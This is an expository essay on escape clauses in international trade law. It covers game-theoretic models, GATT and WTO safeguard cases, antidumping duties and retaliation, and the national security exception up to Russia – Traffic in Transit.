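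A waiting period can also deter false claims. The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards bars a country from protecting the same industry again for as long as its last safeguard measure lasted. A government that uses the clause without needing to may therefore be unable to use it when a real shock arrives. In the running example, a government loses about 0.7 from going without a free clause for one period, which is less than the 1 it gains from a false claim, but it loses about 1.2 over two periods, which is enough to deter the claim. If a real shock does arrive during the wait, however, the government faces the same choice as under a strict agreement.

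An outsider can sometimes check a government's claim that it needs an exception. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models an agreement in which governments can set tariffs freely below a cap but must prove exceptional circumstances to exceed it. Because proof takes substantial resources, the best agreement requires it only where a high tariff would do a lot of harm abroad, and sets a generous cap where the harm would be small. WTO members roughly follow this pattern. In 2007, actual tariffs were below the cap for 54 percent of the products in the paper's sample, whereas between 1995 and 2010 governments started safeguard cases on only about 0.4 percent.

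An arbitrator who is sometimes wrong can still deter false claims under an escape clause. *Arbitration and Renegotiation in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar, 2016) models an arbitrator who receives an imperfect signal of whether a government is really under pressure, and decides how much the government owes. Suppose a false claim gains a government 1, the arbitrator is right three times out of four, and a government must pay 1.4 whenever its claim looks false. A government that makes a false claim then pays 1.05 on average, slightly more than it gains, while an honest government pays only 0.35 on average. Without the arbitrator, an honest government would have to pay more than 1 every time, because the same payment would have to deter false claims.

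Beshkar also finds that the compensation needed to prevent false claims is less than the injured exporters' full loss. A rule that lets a country escape only with its partner's consent is therefore too strict, since the partner would demand at least full compensation. The excess matters because compensation in trade often takes the form of retaliatory tariffs, which harm both countries.

### Pelc's objection

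In these models, cost is the main restraint on the use of escape clauses. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc objected in 2009 that this does not fit the history of GATT. Compensation dwindled after the 1950s, but governments did not start invoking the escape clause constantly, so something other than cost must have restrained them.

Pelc accepts that agreements need flexibility. *The "Architectural Challenge" of International Rules* (2016), the first chapter of Pelc's later book, argues that entirely rigid agreements break at the first obstacle. But the book, *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016), gives flexibility provisions a different task, that of identifying real necessity. During a crisis, the law can do little more than require a government to report the situation and what it has done. On this view, what restrains governments is the need to show that their situation is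 exceptional.

Rosendorff and Milner partly anticipate this objection. They count proving serious injury as part of the cost of using the clause, along with compensation and any plan to restructure the industry. They also point out that governments used antidumping duties, which required no compensation, far more often than the escape clause. So cost probably affected which kind of protection governments chose, even if it was not the only thing that kept them from abusing the escape clause.

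Unlike a payment, which is the same for every government that invokes the clause, a burden of proof is heavier for a government with a weak case. In the example, a clause that costs an honest government only 0.5 could work if governments without a real shock could not prove their claims. But someone other than the government making the claim has to judge the proof. If the clause is self-judging, the burden of proof does little to restrain governments, and the cost of invoking the clause or concern for reputation has to deter false claims.

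### What the models assume

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the shock happens inside the country that invokes the clause. They treat the two countries' shocks as independent but say that correlated shocks would not change the main result. Correlated shocks would probably make the clause less valuable, though, because in the example a government that escapes alone gets 13 before paying, but each gets only 1 if both escape together.

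Because the model depends on domestic shocks, Rosendorff and Milner expect few escape clauses in arms control. They argue that interest groups are less active there and that the armed forces often help negotiate treaties, so leaders face fewer surprises at home. They note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces allowed withdrawal but not temporary departure. But a government that signs an arms treaty also has to worry about surprises abroad, such as a rival's secret programme, and the model leaves these out.

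The payment also has to be visible to the other side. Otherwise, the other side cannot tell a lawful escape from cheating and will punish both the same way. In the model, the international institution confirms that the government has paid and informs the others. It does not force anyone to pay; the government pays because it wants to keep the agreement.

Finally, the government has to comply again once the pressure passes. In the model, each shock lasts one period, and the next period brings a new random draw. But a declining industry may need protection for decades. If one government escaped in every period and paid each time, its partner would usually get a payoff of 0, less than the 1 it could get without an agreement. The partner would then do better to leave, unless it received the payments and they were large enough to make up the difference.

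Park (2009), in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, studies a case where the trigger is a rival's conduct. Each country retaliates based on its own imperfect signals of whether the other has broken the agreement. A country may therefore punish a partner that has complied, and the partner, which cannot see the signal, may mistake an honest error for a pretext. Paying an invocation cost would show that the accuser takes its suspicion seriously, but not that the suspicion is correct. In Park's model, the WTO serves as a source of impartial opinions about possible violations.

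## How trade safeguards have worked under GATT and the WTO

GATT's escape clause goes back to a 1942 trade agreement between the United States and Mexico. When the American law authorizing such agreements came up for renewal in 1945, Congress pressed President Truman to include an escape clause in all future trade agreements, as Beshkar and Bond recount. The United States then proposed much the same wording for the postwar trading system, and it became Article XIX of GATT.

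The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a guide to how GATT members interpreted the clause, reports that delegates at a 1946 drafting conference described it as a temporary relaxation of commitments, not a permanent revision. The clause required unforeseen developments as well as an import surge and serious injury, because a tariff cut is supposed to raise imports. If a rise in imports were enough, a country could take back any concession that had its intended effect.

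### The Hatters' Fur case

GATT members first had to apply these conditions in a dispute over women's hats. The United States had lowered its duties on fur felt hats in 1947, but raised them again in December 1950 after fashions changed in a way that favoured foreign makers. Czechoslovakia, one of the exporters, complained. Trade lawyers call the case Hatters' Fur, although hatters' fur is the raw material, which was the subject of a separate American action in 1952.

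A working party of GATT members, including both countries in the dispute, examined the complaint. Everyone except the United States agreed that a development was unforeseen if the negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee it. A change in hat styles did not qualify, since fashions always change. But the working party accepted that nobody could have foreseen how strongly this change would affect competition. By that reasoning, almost any surge in imports would qualify, because negotiators can rarely predict the size of a change even when they expect one.

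The working party was just as lenient about injury. It found the data inconclusive and gave the United States "the benefit of any reasonable doubt". Czechoslovakia therefore had to prove that American hat makers had not suffered serious injury, although the United States had much better access to the evidence. The ruling brought Article XIX close to being self-judging in practice, although the text did not make it so.

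GATT members adopted the report in October 1951 and advised the United States to monitor the market and restore the concession once its industry could compete. According to the WTO's dispute record, *Assured Life of Tariff Concessions with regard to Article XIX*, the measure ended only in June 1956, when the United States renegotiated the concession.

Article XIX set no time limit on safeguard measures, and their duration varied widely. Switzerland raised its tariff on dessert grapes for five weeks in 1982. Germany restricted coal imports in 1958, and the WTO guide, which covers the period up to 1995, gives no end date for that measure. Compensation became rare. Of the 20 cases up to 1987 in which a government offered or agreed to it, 18 came before 1970. Exporting countries retaliated more often instead. GATT members could disapprove of excessive retaliation but never did.

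### Voluntary export restraints

A country that used Article XIX was supposed to restrict imports from every source, including those that had not contributed to the surge. In 1978 the European Economic Community tried to limit British imports of television sets from South Korea alone. Many GATT members objected that the clause did not allow discrimination. The Community dropped the measure the following year, after South Korea agreed to limit its exports.

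Under a voluntary export restraint, an importing government asked another country to limit its exports. This let the importing government avoid a public finding of injury, a dispute with other suppliers and a demand for compensation. Governments used these restraints for cars, steel and semiconductors, among other goods.

Exporters often agreed to restraints because they feared something worse, but they could also profit. Suppose a company sells 100 machines for 10 each, and each costs 8 to make. If a restraint cuts its sales to 80 and the shortage pushes the price up to 12, its profit rises from 200 to 320. Under a tariff, the importing government would have collected much of that gain. GATT's *International Trade 1987/88* (1988) argued that this made the restraints hard to remove, because established producers in both countries wanted to keep them. It added that discriminatory limits on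 textiles that governments had introduced as a temporary solution were still in place 25 years later.

GATT's director-general wrote in 1984 that export restraints were "clearly contrary" to the rules and escaped them only because governments did not complain. Since the importer had requested the restraint and the exporter had agreed to it, only a third country was likely to complain. One such complaint succeeded in 1988, when a GATT panel found that Japan's controls on cheap semiconductor exports, even if not legally binding, broke the rules. Such cases were rare. SUNS (1987), a trade news bulletin, reported that GATT's secretariat had listed 116 export restraints and similar measures, up from 93 in the previous period. Governments notified only 150 actions under Article XIX from 1950 to 1994.

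Export restraints let governments break the rules with the other side's consent, an option that Rosendorff and Milner's model leaves out. This was often less burdensome than using the escape clause, so making the clause stricter would probably have led more governments to avoid it.

### The design of the 1994 agreement

GATT members tried and failed to reform the system in the 1970s, but succeeded in the negotiations that created the WTO. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, concluded in 1994 and in force since 1995, bans export restraints. It reduces what governments give up when they use the lawful escape clause, but requires them to do more to justify their measures.

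A government must first investigate under procedures it has already published. Importers, exporters and others can give evidence and argue about whether protection would be in the public interest, and the authorities must publish their findings and reasons. In an emergency the government can impose provisional tariffs for up to 200 days, but it must refund them if the authorities do not find injury.

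The investigating authorities have to find serious injury, or the threat of it, to producers who make up all or a major part of the domestic industry. Serious injury is "a significant overall impairment" in the industry's position. A threat must be clearly imminent, and the finding must be based on facts, not conjecture. The authorities look at market share, sales, output, productivity, use of capacity, profits and jobs. Imports must have risen either in absolute terms or relative to domestic production, so they can meet this test even when they are flat, if domestic output is falling.

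The authorities must also show that the increase in imports caused the injury, and they must not attribute harm from other causes, such as falling demand, to imports.

A safeguard measure applies to imports from all sources. Developing countries that each supply no more than 3 percent of imports are exempt, provided that together they supply no more than 9 percent. The importing country can give some suppliers a smaller share of a quota if their exports have grown disproportionately, but it must justify this to the WTO's Committee on Safeguards. A quota should not normally cut imports below their average over the last three representative years.

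A government can extend a measure past the usual four-year limit only if protection is still necessary and there is evidence that the industry is adjusting. The total cannot exceed eight years, or ten for developing countries. If a measure is planned to last more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals, and if it lasts more than three years, the government must review it by the midpoint. An extended measure cannot be stricter than it was at the end of its first term. These rules are meant to stop a declining industry from relying on protection indefinitely.

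Exporting countries can still retaliate if they and the government imposing the safeguard cannot agree on compensation within 30 days. But they must wait until the measure has been in effect for three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the measure complies with the agreement. A government that meets these two conditions can therefore protect an industry for three years without compensating exporting countries or facing retaliation.

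The WTO Agreement on Safeguards required countries to phase out existing export restraints within four years. Each importing country could keep one restraint until the end of 1999, but the agreement listed only one such exception, the European Community's arrangement with Japan on cars. Governments also promised not to encourage private companies to make similar arrangements.

The ban seems to have worked. In *Reassessing the safeguards mess*, Hoekman and Mavroidis (2023) credit the agreement with outlawing export restraints but criticize how the WTO's judges later interpreted the rest of it. Use of the lawful clause also increased. From 1995 to June 2005, WTO members imposed 68 safeguard measures, about six and a half a year, up from a little over three under GATT. Part of the increase probably reflects the WTO's larger membership. But governments still preferred antidumping duties, a less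 demanding substitute, and imposed 1,729 of them in the same period, according to Xinhua's *WTO releases statistics on safeguard measures* (2005).

### The American steel tariffs of 2002

President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on many kinds of steel in March 2002, after the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, had investigated and found serious injury. The tariffs were to last three years and fall each year. Bush exempted Canada, Mexico and some other countries. The European Union, Japan and six other WTO members challenged the tariffs.

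On 10 November 2003 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, ruled that the tariffs were unlawful. The Commission had not adequately explained how unforeseen developments had led to a surge in imports of each kind of steel. It had also counted imports from the exempted countries when assessing the injury. This was a much stricter reading of the rules than in the Hatters' Fur case, where the United States was given the benefit of the doubt.

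Because the steel tariffs did not comply with the agreement, the three-year bar on retaliation no longer protected the United States. The EU had prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus products from Florida, a state that would be important in the 2004 presidential election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December 2003, days before the EU was due to act and about 15 months before they were due to expire.

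Bush said the tariffs had achieved their purpose. American companies that bought steel had also lobbied against them, so the EU's threat was not the only pressure, but the timing suggests the threat mattered a great deal. The case also shows how much a government can gain from an unlawful measure, since American steelmakers had protection for more than 20 months and the WTO does not make a losing country pay for past harm.

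### Sykes's criticism

Other governments lost their cases, as the United States did. Wilson Quarterly's *Murk at the WTO* reports that the Appellate Body had ruled against every safeguard measure that came before it since 1995. Only a small minority of safeguard measures reached the Appellate Body, and exporters had good reason to challenge the ones they thought weakest. Even so, a government that expected a challenge had little hope of winning it.

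In *The safeguards mess*, Sykes (2003) argues that the treaty's conditions for using a safeguard measure are incoherent, and that the Appellate Body made things worse with unhelpful rulings. One difficulty is showing that imports caused the injury. Suppose a new wage agreement raises the costs of domestic steel mills. The mills raise their prices, customers switch to foreign steel, and some mills close. The authorities cannot easily say how much of the injury the imports caused, because imports rose only as a result of the wage agreement.

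The requirement of unforeseen developments also causes problems. The Agreement on Safeguards does not repeat it, but the Appellate Body held in 1999 that it still applied because Article XIX remained in force. Decades after making a concession, a government may therefore have to explain what its negotiators could have expected at the time.

According to Sykes, governments could not use safeguard measures without facing "a near certainty" of defeat. A reply, *The safeguards mess revisited* (2004), questions whether governments should use this kind of protection at all. On that view, a court that strikes down every measure does little harm and may do some good, because litigation can end measures that governments would rather keep. The steel tariffs ended after less than two years, whereas the hat duties lasted more than five.

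This defence is partly right, but it overlooks that the court was supposed to deter false claims. In Beshkar's model, an arbitrator does this because a dishonest government is more likely to lose than an honest one. If every government loses, a ruling doesn't show whether the emergency was genuine. It only limits how long a government can expect to keep a measure that an exporter is willing to challenge. Governments with a real problem then have a reason to look for other ways to protect their industries, and Hoekman and Mavroidis argue that erratic rulings pushed countries towards more discriminatory practices.

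In *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity*, Goldstein and Sykes (2025) link this rigidity to what they call the informal exit of the United States from the WTO. They point to American frustration with the WTO's courts and its inability to agree on new rules. Safeguards can be only part of the explanation, since the United States also objected strongly to rulings on antidumping and other matters.

### Safeguards without an appeals court

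Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has lacked the three judges it needs to hear a case, because the United States has blocked appointments. A panel still hears each WTO dispute first, but the losing side can now make what lawyers call an "appeal into the void." The panel's ruling then never becomes binding, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, which can hurt countries that use safeguards as well as those that challenge them. In 2021 a WTO panel rejected China's complaint about American tariffs on solar panels, a rare victory for a government defending a safeguard. China appealed, so the ruling is not binding.

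Exporting countries depend less on WTO rulings in safeguard disputes than in most other trade disputes, because they can retaliate after giving notice once a safeguard has been in place for three years. Before then, they may retaliate if the safeguard breaks the agreement, but if either side appeals, there can be no final ruling on whether it does, because the WTO's Appellate Body has no members to hear the case. The exporting country then has to wait or act on its own judgement, and the importing country may regard retaliation as a new violation.

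Some WTO members, though not the United States, have agreed to take appeals to arbitrators instead, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations*, a June 2026 post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, noted that Australia, Canada, the EU, New Zealand and the Philippines, which all belong to the MPIA, had started safeguard investigations that year. A dispute among them could therefore still end in a binding decision. The post also suggested that the arbitrators might reconsider the Appellate Body's approach to safeguards, as they had already done on one antidumping question.

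There may soon be more disputes to decide. WTO members started 390 safeguard investigations between 1995 and June 2020, according to the WTO's *Safeguard Initiations by Reporting Member*. Only 4 new investigations began in 2022, followed by 12, 16 and 14 in the next three years. By June 2026 there had been 21 that year, on course to pass the record of 34 set in 2002. A post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog suggested that Chinese exports were part of the reason but found no clear pattern in the products. However, steel and other metals accounted for 12 of the 38 products that the WTO's safeguards committee discussed in April, according to Freight News' *WTO members review safeguard actions, exchange views on measures affecting steel products*.

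When one country restricts steel imports, others can respond with safeguards because the steel is diverted to their markets. The EU introduced a steel safeguard in 2018, after the United States imposed steel tariffs on security grounds. Imports above a quota faced a 25 percent duty. In 2022 a WTO panel upheld several of Turkey's objections, but the EU revised its justification and kept the measure. It lasted until 30 June 2026, when it reached the eight-year limit.

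The EU replaced it the next day with stricter rules. Shanghai Metals Market's *Twin Barriers Force a Trade Reset* (2026) reports that they cut the duty-free quota for steel from 36.11 million to 18.35 million tonnes a year and double the duty on imports above it to 50 percent. The quotas no longer grow each year, as the safeguard required. Protection therefore continued after the safeguard reached its time limit. To change its tariff commitments, the EU turned to GATT's Article XXVIII, the renegotiation procedure that the United States used for hats in 1956. The procedure does not require the EU to prove injury, but exporting countries can ask for compensation and withdraw concessions of their own if they do not receive it.

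## Trade duties tied to a rival's conduct

Governments can also restrict imports when they find fault with the exporter, which safeguard measures do not require. An antidumping duty is a tariff on goods a foreign company sells too cheaply, and a countervailing duty is a tariff on goods a foreign government has subsidized. Both also require that the imports harm a domestic industry.

### From price gap to duty

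Under the WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI* (the Anti-Dumping Agreement), a company dumps a product if it exports it for less than its normal value, which is usually the price the company charges at home. If a steelmaker charges 100 a tonne at home and 80 for exports, the gap of 20 is 25 percent of the export price, so the dumping margin is 25 percent. The importing country can charge a duty of up to 25 percent, enough to bring the price back to 100. The agreement encourages, but does not require, a lower duty if that would be enough to remove the injury to domestic producers.

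Investigators must also find that the dumped imports are causing material injury to domestic producers, as the Jean Monnet Program's *Trade Remedies* (2025) explains. Material injury is a lower standard than the serious injury that safeguards require.

A countervailing duty cannot exceed the subsidy it offsets. If a government pays its steelmakers $8 for every tonne they export at $80, the duty can be at most 10 percent. These duties respond to a government's own conduct, whereas dumping is usually a pricing decision by a private company, which WTO rules do not forbid. According to Sola Perez, the EU's most economically significant new case of 2024 concerned countervailing duties on battery electric cars from China.

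An exporter can end an antidumping duty by changing its behaviour. If the steelmaker raises its export price to 100, the margin falls to zero and the steelmaker can ask for a review. According to the International Trade Administration, the duty expires after five years even if the price doesn't change, unless the authorities find that ending it would lead to more dumping and injury. But the importing country's own authorities carry out this five-year review, and they can renew the duty repeatedly, whereas safeguard measures have a final time limit.

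### Why governments prefer antidumping

A government that imposes an antidumping duty, unlike one that uses a safeguard measure, owes no compensation and does not have to show that developments were unforeseen. It can also target a single country and set different rates for different companies without provoking every other supplier.

The investigators also work for the importing government. In the United States, the Commerce Department decides whether there was dumping, and the International Trade Commission decides whether it caused injury. Blonigen and Bown (2003) write in *Antidumping and retaliation threats* that the Commerce Department finds dumping almost every time, so the outcome depends largely on the injury test. Of the 638 American decisions they studied from 1980 to 1998, 286 ended in duties, 244 in rejection, and 108 in a settlement or withdrawal.

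A withdrawn case can still restrict trade. The economist Thomas Prusa estimated that 80 to 90 percent of withdrawals involved some agreement between the domestic and foreign industries, and found that settlements restricted trade at least as much as duties did. Exporters may prefer to settle because they keep the extra money from higher prices, as they do under a voluntary export restraint. Under a duty, the importing government would collect that money.

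WTO figures published by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn show how often governments used each instrument between January 1995 and June 2005.

| Instrument | Investigations started | Measures imposed | Measures per 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidumping duties | 2,743 | 1,729 | 63 |
| Countervailing duties | 176 | 108 | 61 |
| Safeguard measures | 139 | 68 | 49 |

Antidumping duties made up about nine in ten of these measures. The figures somewhat exaggerate how much more common they were than safeguards, because the WTO counts antidumping actions against five countries over the same product as five, while one safeguard covers all suppliers. But even if every antidumping duty belonged to a group of five, there would be about 346 groups, compared with 68 safeguards.

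Governments still rely on antidumping. Brazil alone had started 442 antidumping investigations by June 2023, according to the WTO's *Anti-dumping Sectoral Distribution of Initiations by Reporting Member*. All WTO members together had started fewer safeguard investigations than that by June 2020. *Antidumping protectionism and globalized economies*, which covers 33 countries up to 2022, reports that countries now use antidumping measures twice as often as in 1995.

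### Zeroing and other ways to tilt a finding

Investigators compare many export sales with the normal value, and their choice of method can create a dumping margin where there would otherwise be none. Suppose the steelmaker exports one tonne at 80 and another at 120, while the normal value is 100. Its average export price equals the normal value, so it is not dumping on average. Under a method called zeroing, investigators count the gap of 20 on the cheaper sale but treat the gap of −20 on the other as zero. That leaves 20 of dumping on exports worth 200, a margin of 10 percent. If the second tonne sold for 140, the company would be charging more abroad than at home on average, but zeroing would still produce a margin of about 9 percent.

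In 2001, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU's use of zeroing in a dispute India had brought over bed linen. The United States then lost a series of cases over the same practice. It gave up zeroing in most new investigations in 2007 and in most periodic reviews in 2012, but kept it for exporters that seemed to be charging particular customers or regions much less than others. The Appellate Body rejected this use too in 2016, but a WTO panel accepted it in 2019 in a dispute over Canadian softwood lumber. Canada appealed, but the Appellate Body lost its quorum before deciding the case.

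Zeroing also makes a duty less effective at changing what exporters do. A company has less reason to raise its export prices if it would still face a duty after raising their average to the level it charges at home.

The legal test is loose in other ways. Low export prices do the most harm when a company uses them to drive out competitors and then raises its prices, but a 1998 estimate put fewer than 10 percent of American antidumping cases in this category. The Minneapolis Fed's *Antidumping the freetrade antacid* notes that trade negotiators in 1979 dropped the requirement that dumped imports be the principal cause of the injury. Domestic producers can therefore win protection even when most of their problems have other causes.

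An exporting country can challenge antidumping findings at the WTO, so they are not entirely self-judging. According to Bown (2005), *Trade Remedies and World Trade Organization Dispute Settlement*, 21 of the 154 WTO disputes in 1995–98 were over antidumping and similar measures, as were 78 of the 167 in 1999–2004. But a panel has to accept the investigators' evaluation of the facts if it was unbiased and objective, even if the panel would have reached a different conclusion. A government therefore has considerable freedom in judging a foreign company's conduct.

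### Does the threat of retaliation deter?

A country whose exporters face antidumping duties can start cases of its own. In 2001 American steelmakers brought a case over cold-rolled steel from European producers, including Thyssen Krupp of Germany. The next year Thyssen Krupp brought a case in the EU against American producers of the same steel. Companies that expect a case in return may hesitate to ask for protection.

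Blonigen and Bown found evidence of such restraint. In the 2,015 instances they identified where American producers could have named a particular country in an antidumping petition, the producers did so 638 times. Producers were less likely to name a country that had an antidumping law and bought a lot of their exports. When such a country's share of American exports of the product rose from 6.2 to 20.2 percent, its estimated chance of being named fell from 42.3 to 38.1 percent. The effect was about twice as large, or larger, when Blonigen and Bown used exports from the whole industry.

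Blonigen and Bown also found that, among countries that had previously brought a trade dispute against the United States, American authorities were 8 to 10 percent less likely to rule against one that bought 13.9 percent of American exports than one that bought 5 percent. This effect was clear only from 1990, when GATT's formal procedure for antidumping disputes came into use. Countries that buy little from the United States have little power to retaliate, so this deterrence protects them least. They suggested that the spread of antidumping laws might lead to a "cold war" in which governments hold back because others can retaliate.

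Evidence from the following years is less encouraging. *The Spread of Antidumping Regimes and the Role of Retaliation in Filings* (Feinberg and Reynolds, 2006) found that retaliation was a significant motive in antidumping cases from 1995 to 2003. Using the same sample, *Friendly Fire?* (Feinberg and Reynolds, 2008) estimated that a country was 0.59 percentage points more likely to file against another country's industry if that other country had targeted the filing country the year before.

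Filings against any given country and industry are rare, so that figure is larger than it sounds. In a similar sample, *Tariff Liberalization and Increased Administrative Protection* (Feinberg and Olson 2005) found at least one filing in only 0.49 percent of the possible combinations of importer, exporter, industry and year. It estimated that a filing in one year made another three times as likely the next year.

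The United States faced more retaliation than most countries. Feinberg and Reynolds simulated the abolition of American antidumping, and the predicted number of antidumping cases against American exporters between 1996 and 2003 fell from 100 to 76. They found no sign that countries dependent on the American market filed fewer cases for fear of American retaliation.

Retaliation may have deterred so little because it often hit a different industry. Metals made up 59 percent of American cases from 1995 to 2003, while chemicals and plastics made up 62 percent of foreign cases against American exporters. Feinberg and Reynolds found that countries retaliated against the United States as a whole, most clearly in chemicals, but found no evidence that individual industries retaliated against their direct competitors. An American steelmaker could therefore seek protection and leave chemical companies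 to face much of the response. This is compatible with Blonigen and Bown's results, because a company may still hold back when its own exports are at risk.

Retaliation can also affect the findings in antidumping cases. Francois and Niels, cited by Feinberg and Reynolds, found that Mexican antidumping petitions were three times as likely to succeed against countries that had opened a case against Mexican exports the year before. A dumping finding should depend on the foreign company's prices, regardless of what its government has done to Mexican exporters.

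Chinese law allows the government to retaliate with "corresponding measures" against a country that uses antidumping in a way that discriminates against Chinese exports. *Retaliatory Antidumping by China* (Osang and Warren, 2018) counts a Chinese case as retaliatory if it came within a year of a case against China by the country it targets. On that definition, only 28 of China's 232 cases between 1995 and 2015 were retaliatory, although they count as responses to 162 of the 1,045 cases against China. Some of the 28 may have been coincidences. China was more likely to retaliate against countries from which it imported more. India brought 175 cases against China, the most of any country, but faced only 7 Chinese cases in total.

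### How antidumping laws spread

Before 1980, Australia, Canada, the European Community, New Zealand and the United States were the main users of antidumping. Vandenbussche and Zanardi (2007), in *What Explains the Proliferation of Antidumping Laws?*, report that the number of countries with an antidumping law rose from 36 in 1980 to 97 in 2003. They followed 108 countries that had no such law at the start, and 61 of them adopted one.

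Countries whose exporters had faced antidumping duties abroad were more likely to adopt an antidumping law of their own and to use it. About 12 more antidumping measures against a country's exporters raised its chance of adopting a law in a given year by 14.4 percent. Among countries that already had a law, two more measures in the previous year raised the chance of using it for the first time by 22 percent.

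Retaliation was one of several reasons countries adopted antidumping laws. Vandenbussche and Zanardi found that joining the WTO within the previous five years raised the chance of adoption by 82.4 percent, although membership does not require such a law. Large cuts in trade barriers, a big chemical industry and neighbours with antidumping laws also made adoption more likely.

Countries soon used the new laws heavily. Bown (2008) compares the last ten years of GATT with the first ten of the WTO. Investigations by nine developing countries new to antidumping rose from 336 to 1,045, and India's alone rose from 9 to 400. Investigations by Australia, Canada, the EU and the United States fell from 1,509 to 962. This fits the idea that older users became more cautious once others could retaliate, but the combined total still rose.

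Duties can also spread without any wish to retaliate. Exporters facing duties in one market divert their goods to others, which may then impose duties too, as happened with steel safeguards. *Antidumping Echoing* (2016) finds that cases in which several importing countries act in turn against the same exporter account for 20.5 percent of the petitions that led to measures.

### The case for antidumping

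An antidumping duty covers one product and cannot exceed the dumping margin, and exporters can challenge it. According to Blonigen and Bown, the products named in American petitions in a typical year make up less than 5 percent of manufacturing. A government that can help one industry this way may be less likely to abandon a whole trade agreement.

Governments may also be more willing to cut tariffs if they know they can use antidumping duties later. Feinberg and Olson found that each 1 percent cut that a country promised in the negotiations that created the WTO made it 2.3 percent more likely to file an antidumping case in the affected industry in the first year, and 6.8 percent more likely by 2003. The effect came from newer users of antidumping; among traditional users, bigger cuts went with fewer filings. Governments may have taken back some of what they had promised, or they may have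 promised more because they knew they could take some of it back.

The political scientists Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt found that countries able to use antidumping make deeper tariff commitments, which supports the second explanation. But Vandenbussche and Zanardi cite research by Moore and Zanardi that found no evidence that adopting an antidumping law led developing countries to open their markets further.

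Antidumping duties can greatly reduce trade. Vandenbussche and Zanardi report an estimate that opening up to trade increased India's imports by 11.3 percent between 1991 and 2001, while its antidumping duties reduced them by 10.2 percent. They argue that governments should help struggling industries through safeguards, which require no accusation against a foreign company, and that the WTO should loosen the rules for safeguards if they are too strict. Tightening antidumping rules alone might push governments towards other kinds of protection, just as the strict conditions for safeguards helped push them towards antidumping.

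## The national security exception in trade law

Safeguards, antidumping duties and countervailing duties all require an investigation into harm at home. Article XXI of GATT, the security exception, requires neither an investigation nor any harm. Its paragraph (b) leaves a member free to act in any way "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in one of three circumstances:

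- The action relates to fissionable materials, such as uranium for reactors or weapons, or to their sources.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
- The member takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

A member that uses the exception owes no compensation and faces no time limit. Paragraph (a) also lets it withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its security. Governments kept almost the same wording when they wrote the WTO's agreements on services and intellectual property nearly fifty years later, according to the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025).

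### What "which it considers" covers

The first WTO panel to interpret the exception, in *Russia* (2019), identified three ways to read the words "which it considers". The narrowest reading lets a member decide for itself only whether its action is necessary. A wider reading also lets it decide what its essential security interests are. The widest lets it decide as well whether any of the three circumstances listed in Article XXI(b) exists. The provision would then be entirely self-judging, and a government could establish that an emergency exists simply by declaring one.

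Russia and the United States have both defended the widest reading. The arguments for it are that a government may have secret information about a threat and that trade lawyers in Geneva have no special knowledge of wars. In 1982 the United States also argued that no country could take part in GATT if doing so meant giving up every means short of force to protect its security. The main objection is that the three circumstances would then restrict nothing, so there would have been no point in listing them.

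The Americans who drafted the clause in 1947 disagreed about who should interpret it. A representative of the War Department wanted each country to interpret the exception for itself. Others in the delegation thought some governments would abuse that freedom, and one said it would be better to abandon the charter they were negotiating than to let countries escape it on the pretext of national security. The second group won the delegation's vote, and the resulting draft let each member judge whether a measure was necessary, but not whether the listed circumstances existed.

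At the negotiations in Geneva, a Dutch delegate asked what an "emergency in international relations" was, and whether the Netherlands could claim one to protect its farmers because several peace treaties were still unsigned. The American delegate replied that the drafters had in mind the two years before the United States entered the Second World War, when it was at peace but already had to control its trade tightly. The delegate added that an exception for anything relating to security "would permit anything under the sun".

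### Cheese, shoes and embargoes

Congress tested the exception early, in 1951, when it limited imports of cheese and other dairy products and declared in the law that the limits were necessary for the country's essential security interests. Denmark agreed with a Canadian remark that national security seemed to have little connection with cheese, as did much of the American government. A senior agriculture official warned Congress that other countries would use the same excuse against American farm exports. The United States admitted that it had broken the rules, and from 1952 until 1959 GATT members authorised the Netherlands to limit its imports of American flour in return.

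Sweden made a similar claim in 1975, when it imposed quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. Its shoe industry had been shrinking since the 1960s, and Sweden said the decline critically threatened its planning for a war, in which it would have to supply its own people. But it also said that production costs were high and that the industry needed time to recover, which is the usual argument for a safeguard measure. Nothing resembling an emergency in international relations had happened, and Sweden claimed only to be following "the spirit of Article XXI". Other governments doubted the justification. Sweden offered to consult them, and ended the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in July 1977.

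No GATT panel ever ruled on such a claim. Until 1989 GATT members set up panels by consensus, so a government could block a case against itself or restrict what the panel looked at. After the United States imposed a complete trade embargo on Nicaragua in 1985, it agreed to a panel only on condition that the panel did not examine its use of Article XXI. The panel therefore could not decide whether the United States was complying with GATT.

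In 2019, the WTO panel found that most past uses of the emergency clause concerned armed conflict or an acute international crisis, and that members had generally shown restraint. This evidence is incomplete because the panel left out measures that governments had announced without provoking a debate. Restraint was also fairly easy, since a government that wanted to protect its shoemakers could ask for a voluntary export restraint or start an antidumping case without invoking the emergency clause.

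Lawyers have used the same history to argue about who decides whether the exception applies. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) concludes that the history does not support an entirely self-judging clause. The panel was more cautious and found that members had no common understanding either way.

### Russia – Traffic in Transit

On 1 January 2016 Russia stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the Ukraine-Russia border by road or rail. The goods had to enter Russia through Belarus, with special seals and registration cards. In July Russia extended the rule to goods bound for the Kyrgyz Republic and banned some goods from transit entirely, including any on which Russia and its customs partners charged a tariff. GATT guarantees freedom of transit, and Ukraine complained to the WTO that September.

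Russia defended the restrictions on security grounds rather than under the ordinary rules. It argued that there had been an emergency in international relations since 2014, that it had acted to protect its essential security interests, and that the panel had no power to look any further. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, agreed that a panel could not rule on the matter.

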